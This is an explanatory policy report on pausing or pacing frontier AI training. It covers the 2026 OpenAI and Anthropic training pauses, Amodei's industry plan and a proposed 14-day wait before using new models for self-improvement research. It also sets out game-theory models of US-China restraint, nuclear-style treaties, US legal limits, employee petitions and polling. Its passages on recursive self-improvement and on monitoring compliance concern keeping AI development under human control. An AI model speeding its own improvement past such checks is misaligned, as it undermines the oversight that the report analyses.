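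| Case | What stopped | What customers kept | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and some internal use with tools | Existing products | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run and much of the work on Astra |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use with tools of the most capable models | No reported loss of access | Six days from the announcement |
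| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Earlier models | A successor came out in November |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Existing models | At least six weeks |

### From weeks to years

These cases show that a company can stop some of its training and keep serving customers, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do so for years. Customers had little reason to leave during pauses this short, and OpenAI had new models to sell soon afterwards. Customers would have more reason to leave a company that sold the same model for three years while a rival improved.

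Research also continues during a pause, so developers recover some of the lost time. If algorithmic progress continues at its historical threefold yearly rate, a run that starts six weeks later needs about 12% less computation for the same result. At the ninefold rate considered earlier, it needs 22% less. Anthropic's transfer of researchers to safety should reduce this effect. A long halt that didn't restrict capabilities research would make the effect much larger, and the first run afterward could produce a sudden jump in capabilities.

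Commercial pressure may also grow the longer a pause lasts. Both companies were preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. He thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. A short pause can therefore help a company keep people it needs, but that incentive probably wouldn't sustain a halt of several years, when researchers might leave for a rival that was still training.

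Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause as a possible guide for the future. She argued that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether or not it chooses to, rather than imposing a fixed delay. OpenAI set such conditions in September, promising to resume only after it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, but its own staff judged whether it had met those conditions.

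OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. That is a sensible way to handle faults that first appear in small incidents, but it would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who want to stop training before anyone builds a model whose first serious incident is a catastrophe. Anthropic's delay is closer to their idea because the company didn't wait for an incident, although it planned to stop for weeks and the halt they propose could last decades.

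### Amodei's plan for the industry

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not come in strict order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

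The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Help from the White House looked doubtful in September, when President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

His November essay outlined a law based on the plan, with the five elements listed earlier. By then, Anthropic had voluntarily taken steps towards several of them. It had admitted METR's team, and it presented the six-week delay as an example of pacing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

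Amodei argues for slowing down because he believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. Anthropic's delay provides about a ninth of a year. Even if every leading company matched it, the industry would need eight or nine such delays to gain one year.

Amodei rejects a full halt partly because of AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states developing it first. He also argues that a careful company at the front can pull the industry towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts recruits, and the companies they turned down become interested in it too. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that stopped for years would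 lose the lead that gives it this influence. Still, Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

RogerDearnaley offers a simple calculation in defence of this position. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. If only Anthropic stops, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. The figures are invented, but they show why someone who takes the danger seriously might keep building. However, every company can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one. If each believes its rivals are 20 points worse, none will stop, even if all of them would prefer a joint halt. Amodei's second and third steps address this problem, but Anthropic cannot take those steps by itself.

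OpenAI's leaders reach a similar conclusion. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Anthropic and OpenAI both support slowing down at chosen points, but neither offers to stop at the present level of capability. According to Axios, Anthropic had called for a global pause in a June blog post, but Amodei rejects both pausing and stopping in his November essay.

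### A speed limit on self-improvement

Lotz reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei presents this part of his plan as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement.

How much this slows the company depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one did, and researchers go on using the old one during the wait, the time lost is

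14 × (1 − 1/r) days.

If a model speeds up research by 10%, the company loses a little over one day. It loses seven days if the model doubles the pace, and almost 13 if the model makes research ten times as fast. If the speed-up from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 in METR's small pilot held for all research, the company would lose about six days.

The waiting period therefore slows progress most when self-improvement is accelerating and least when a new model adds little, which is sensible for a speed limit. But each wait can set progress back by at most 14 days. If models came to design their successors in a week, two-week waits would slow the process considerably but not stop it. The wait may be most useful for giving people time to test a model before it helps build the next one.

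A wait would be difficult to enforce if governments made it compulsory. Inspectors would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research done with the same model, and Pachocki's examples suggest the two often overlap. Companies would also have an incentive to decide that their latest model did not advance the frontier. Still, a wait is one of the few proposals that directly address the acceleration METR measured, and a company can try it without taking anything away from its customers.

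### The charge of self-interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that AI companies should not regulate themselves. He accepts that Amodei is sincere. But Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race, was about to sell shares, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. He thinks each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way.

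Like Gyges, Karpf doubts that monitoring works without government power behind it. He also says that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid engineers will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares this to Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to expose its fraud.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The November delay, which came after Karpf's article, is some evidence for this. Altman likewise defended OpenAI's August pause as keeping an old promise to act if capabilities outpaced safety. OpenAI says its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computation for investigating the attack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Those sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the delays are better evidence of sacrifice.

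The history of the companies' written commitments supports Karpf more than these replies do. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, months before it decided that it needed more time after all. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its framework, but by 18 August it was already rewriting the framework, and Astra went on sale within weeks. The revision may well be an improvement, since much of the text dated from 2023 and described some dangers as theoretical that had since become real. But customers and rivals cannot rely for long on a limit that a company sets for itself and can change at will.

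A law would remove that discretion, and Amodei is asking for one. His support for stricter state rules is hard to reconcile with Karpf's claim that he trusts the industry to regulate itself. It does less to answer the charge that Anthropic stands to gain an advantage, because a law based on practices Anthropic has already adopted would burden its rivals more.

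## Whether rival states, companies and voters would accept the limit

A law could stop a company from rewriting its own limits, but only in the country that passed it. To last, a limit on training would also have to survive competition between states, court challenges and changes of government.

### A game between two governments

A simple game theory table can represent the choice facing the United States and China. Each government either lets its companies train more capable models or limits them to the models they already have. The scores, listed with the American one first, are arbitrary and indicate only how each side ranks the outcomes.

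| | China holds back | China trains |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States trains | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States scores one point more by training, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both train and get 2 points each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the companies, whose leaders increasingly thought that AI might soon have to slow down but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

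If both governments fear a catastrophe that would hurt everyone no matter who caused it, every outcome except joint restraint gets a lower score.

| | China holds back | China trains |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States trains | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Training alone now pays only 2, so neither side gains by breaking a halt that the other observes. But a government that expects its rival to train still does better by training too, since 1 beats 0. The outcome therefore depends on trust. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

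3p > 2p + (1 − p), that is, when p > 1/2.

Inspections can raise p, and they would help even without the fear of catastrophe. With the payoffs in the first table, a side that trains secretly during a halt gets 4 if inspectors miss the violation and 2 if they find it early enough for the other side to resume training. If d is the probability of early detection, secret training yields an average of 4 − 2d, which is less than the 3 for keeping the agreement when d exceeds one half.

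Letting people keep existing AI makes joint restraint more attractive. If a halt meant giving up AI altogether, restraint might be worth less than the payoff of 2 that each side gets from racing, in which case neither would sign. But the chips serving those users would stay in place, so a government that left the agreement could start a large training run within days.

The two governments may also rank the outcomes differently. If China feared catastrophe and the United States did not, the United States would train more capable systems and China would follow. President Trump's reasoning fits the first table. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has resisted a slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage. MIRI's view is at the other extreme, that superintelligence would kill everyone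 no matter who built it. If so, every outcome except joint restraint is worth nothing, and a government loses nothing by holding back even if it distrusts its rival.

A game with two players and two moves is also too simple. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped training more capable systems without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up with them, probably in a couple of years. Governments can also slow down without stopping, and change course as they learn more.

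### How long the United States could wait

In 2025, MIRI estimated that an American halt might gain about six months. Amodei gave a similar figure in November 2026, a lead of rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A lead of that length matters more when progress is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leading model can, and a model a year behind can handle tasks about a tenth as long.

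The six-month estimate assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace after the Americans stopped. They might slow down if they rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, because they would have no newer American models to copy. The programmer Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

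The gap in computing power looks much wider. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so a training run that occupied Colossus 2 for a month would take about 14 months at the Chinese site. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

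If methods become three times as efficient each year, a fourteenfold shortage of computation should put a developer about 2.4 years behind. Chinese models are not nearly that far behind. Comparing two sites is a poor way to measure the gap between two countries, but the mismatch suggests that Chinese developers make up for scarce chips in other ways, such as efficient methods, smuggled hardware or distillation. The American government would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on export controls to protect its lead during a long halt of its own.

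Open-weight models, whose weights are public, further complicate a national halt. The best of them are Chinese and only months behind the leading American models. Nobody can recall them, so a state outside any agreement would keep a capable model and could continue fine-tuning it.

If the United States stopped training and China did not, Chinese developers could keep publishing better models that Americans could download. American lawmakers would then have to decide whether a model trained abroad after the halt counts as existing AI. If such models were allowed, schools and offices would gradually switch to them, and American companies would lose customers with no gain in safety. Otherwise, the government would have to police downloads. According to Willison, even Anthropic, which did not sign an open-source letter in July 2026, said at the time that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights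 models". A treaty that included China would largely avoid the problem.

### Treaties modelled on nuclear control

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of their agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They think the two countries could bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or by threatening sanctions. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project heading for superintelligence.

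*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows from two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets most of its members have nuclear energy but not nuclear weapons. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would likewise spread the benefits of AI and monitor how countries regulate frontier training. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips, which would give the agency leverage.

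Belfield would develop the agency from the existing network of national AI safety institutes and begin the chip agreement with a register that gives every advanced chip a unique number. Companies would first notify their governments of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval. Frontier training would continue under licence, so states would give up much less than under the MIRI draft.

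*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of AI models above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and a network of national safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Governments might find this easier to sign than an immediate halt, because development would stop later, if at all.

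But the auditors would have to recognise the danger in time, and Scholefield and colleagues report that the science of testing AI models is still immature. They describe a disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore suggests tests that would leave little room for doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

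How much a conditional treaty restricts would depend on who bears the burden of proof. The tests are still immature, so the evidence will often be unclear. In those cases, training would continue if inspectors had to prove danger and stop if developers had to prove safety.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Belfield supports the analogy by arguing that the supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Frontier training also needs huge, visible buildings.

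Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, written in response to the 2023 open letter, argues the opposite, that uranium and centrifuges are hard to get and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses. Belfield is right about frontier data centres, but the Brookings argument holds for small training runs and research, which need no special building.

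The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest over time, because the uranium needed for a bomb does not fall by two thirds every year, as the computation needed for a given AI capability has. Belfield says that significant algorithmic improvements would make the proposed institutions much less compelling. Belfield also suggests that frontier training runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would put them out of reach of almost everyone. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so cost is a lower barrier than Belfield expected. Model weights are also much easier to steal than bombs, because a thief can copy them without limit.

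India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea withdrew and built a bomb, but more than half a century after the treaty was signed, only nine states have nuclear weapons. A similar result for AI would satisfy a government that mainly wanted to slow the spread of dangerous models, but not MIRI, which expects a single superintelligence to be fatal wherever it is built.

The MIRI draft would also require more of the strongest states than the NPT did. The NPT let five nuclear powers keep their weapons if they made a general promise to negotiate disarmament, while the MIRI draft would make the two leading AI powers stop first. Other countries might resent this less, but the leaders have more to lose by signing. The United States would give up a lead that it may expect to grow, and China would have to accept a freeze while its models were behind.

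### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed to much less than a limit on training. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Neither step limits training, but auditors with access to a company's records could later help check whether it is complying with a limit.

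On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announced subjects do not include a cap on training. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes both the United States and China.

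Five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California call on AI companies not to wait for governments and to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that outsiders can verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They want this in addition to legislation, because they think AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. The companies would still face the risk of antitrust lawsuits.

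All these efforts are closer to pacing AI development than to halting it. Scher and colleagues admitted in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They described the agreement as an end goal, with a staged plan for reaching it.

### Who would gain power from a freeze

A freeze favours whoever has the best models on the day it begins. Suppose one company has a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the MIRI draft takes effect. The company could keep selling access to it, while a new competitor could train a model with no more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth as much. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the competitor could match the old model after about 3.6 years. The research restrictions are meant to prevent such improvements, so they would also protect the established company from competition.

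Supporters of a freeze have some good replies. Investors value the leading companies largely for what they may build next, so a freeze would remove much of that value. Open-weight models would remain available as cheaper alternatives, which would limit what anyone could charge. A government could also require the owners of the strongest models to offer all customers access on equal terms, as some countries do with telephone networks and power lines. The MIRI draft has no such rule in its main provisions, and it would need one if the halt lasted decades.

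Licensing raises a milder form of the problem, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. Belfield replies that a high compute threshold exempts small developers, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run costs.

The other worry is that governments would keep stronger models for themselves and leave the public with older ones. Several proposals would lead to this by allowing official development above the public limit. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft by Bilge in which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would reserve development above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium.

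Belfield argues that such a project, run by the United States, its allies and companies, would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single state. That may be true for citizens of the allied countries. But the project would look to China like the lone trainer in the first table, and China would have strong reason to start its own.

The MIRI draft avoids this by applying its cap to governments as well. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would still create some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. Their case is stronger than the case for an official laboratory, but it depends on inspecting military data centres, where the draft gives inspectors the least access. Broad public access to existing models would also reduce the risk somewhat, since a government with a monopoly on all AI would be more dangerous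 than one with a modest lead.

### Whether American law would allow it

Brookings argued in 2023 that no federal or state agency had clear authority to order a national moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, exists partly to protect competition, and a moratorium would make companies stop and restart training at the same time. Congress has broad but limited power over commerce. Brookings also found a good but untested argument that the First Amendment protects a company's right to train a model on data it obtained lawfully.

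Congress could solve the problem of authority by passing a statute such as the Sanders–Casar bill. A treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the senators present, more than an ordinary bill needs. The free-speech argument is harder to dismiss. A court might treat a cap on computation as a rule about conduct, because it applies regardless of what the data contain, and judge it more leniently than a ban on publishing research. A law that capped large training runs and left research alone would therefore be easier to defend in court, but it would hold capability down for less time than a law that also restricted research.

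Brookings' practical objections have held up less well. It thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, so it expected the government to rely on companies to report themselves. Prototype sensors have since made detection more plausible. Brookings also asked what measure of size a law could use, and European lawmakers have since adopted a FLOP threshold. Finally, it expected confusion at the end of a six-month moratorium, when some people would want to extend it and others to drop it. Setting conditions for lifting a halt would reduce that confusion only if people could agree on whether the conditions had been met.

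The objection that a moratorium would delay AI's benefits in education also looks weaker now, because students already use capable models and trials have not shown that stronger ones teach better. Brookings' last objection, that an American moratorium would not bind anyone abroad, is as strong as it was in 2023.

### What AI company employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

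akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff accounted for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. A week later Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, put the total at more than 1,300. Gottheimer, a member of Congress from New Jersey, backed the statement and called for mandatory rules.

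Only a small share of the companies' employees signed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, quotes a count by Andrew Trask based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. By the first evening, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the others work in sales or administration, or may not have seen the statement yet, so these figures do not measure opposition, but they do not show majority support either. The signatories' seniority and the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence that the companies would cooperate. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, was missing.

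The statement does not call for a slowdown or halt to begin, and it does not cover existing models, so people with very different aims could sign it. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". A colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, argued that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

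Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would close a bridge immediately if engineers disagreed that way about its safety. But a halt would need largely the same tools the signatories want, such as ways to check how much training a company is doing, so a government could start building them before choosing between pacing and a halt.

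Surveys of AI researchers cover their views on danger more than their views on policy. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences. Of those surveyed, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who holds that view could favour a halt, or could think, like Amodei, that careful developers should keep going.

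### What voters have told pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found this in September, as Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had in February. Other pollsters asked what to do about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four possible speeds for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about superhuman AI, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down the answers. Common Dreams reports a Data for Progress poll on Sanders and Casar's proposal. Fox News's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) described a choice between caution and speed.

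| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Adults | Speed of AI's advance | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% unsure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | What AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
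| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI | 30% never develop it, 34% only once it is shown to be safe and controllable |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | More than two thirds in favour |
| Fox News | Published 18 December 2025 | Registered voters | Caution or speed | About 80% caution, 20% speed to stay ahead of countries like China |

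Most Democrats and most Republicans are concerned about the pace of AI development, but the majority is larger among Democrats. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap around the end of May, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. The difference between the polls may reflect the pollsters' different methods, but Republicans may also have moved towards the president's position over the summer.

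Slowing AI development appears more popular than stopping it, and support for a complete stop depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two thirds of adults in its survey that year supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Only 30% chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, where people could also choose to slow down. The institute campaigns for restrictions and organised a public statement against superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but the option to slow down probably explains much of the difference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

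Competition with China seems to worry voters less than it worries the president. Only about a fifth of voters chose speed in the Fox News poll, even though the question mentioned China. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

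People also accept slower progress in return for safety, at least in principle. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Gallup found that 80% would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% put speed first. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. None of these questions specified what respondents would lose. People might answer differently if the question mentioned a later cure for a disease or a fall in the value of their pension.

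It is less clear whom voters would trust to run a limit. An AP-NORC poll found that 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. A Quinnipiac poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Voters might trust an independent regulator more, but politicians would still have to create it and companies would have to give it information.

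None of these questions was about keeping today's AI in use while stopping the training of anything more capable. Quinnipiac's option to stop is the closest, but its wording leaves unclear whether existing systems would stay available. Some of the 47% who preferred to slow down may have feared losing tools they use and might accept a halt that let them keep those tools, while others may want better AI to arrive, but later.

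A pollster could test this by dividing a sample at random into three groups. The first would hear only that companies must stop training more powerful AI until independent experts judge it safe. The second would also hear that every existing product would stay available, and the third would hear all of this and that China might continue training. Comparing the first two groups would show how much support the promise to keep existing AI adds, and comparing the second and third would show how much of that support remains without a treaty.
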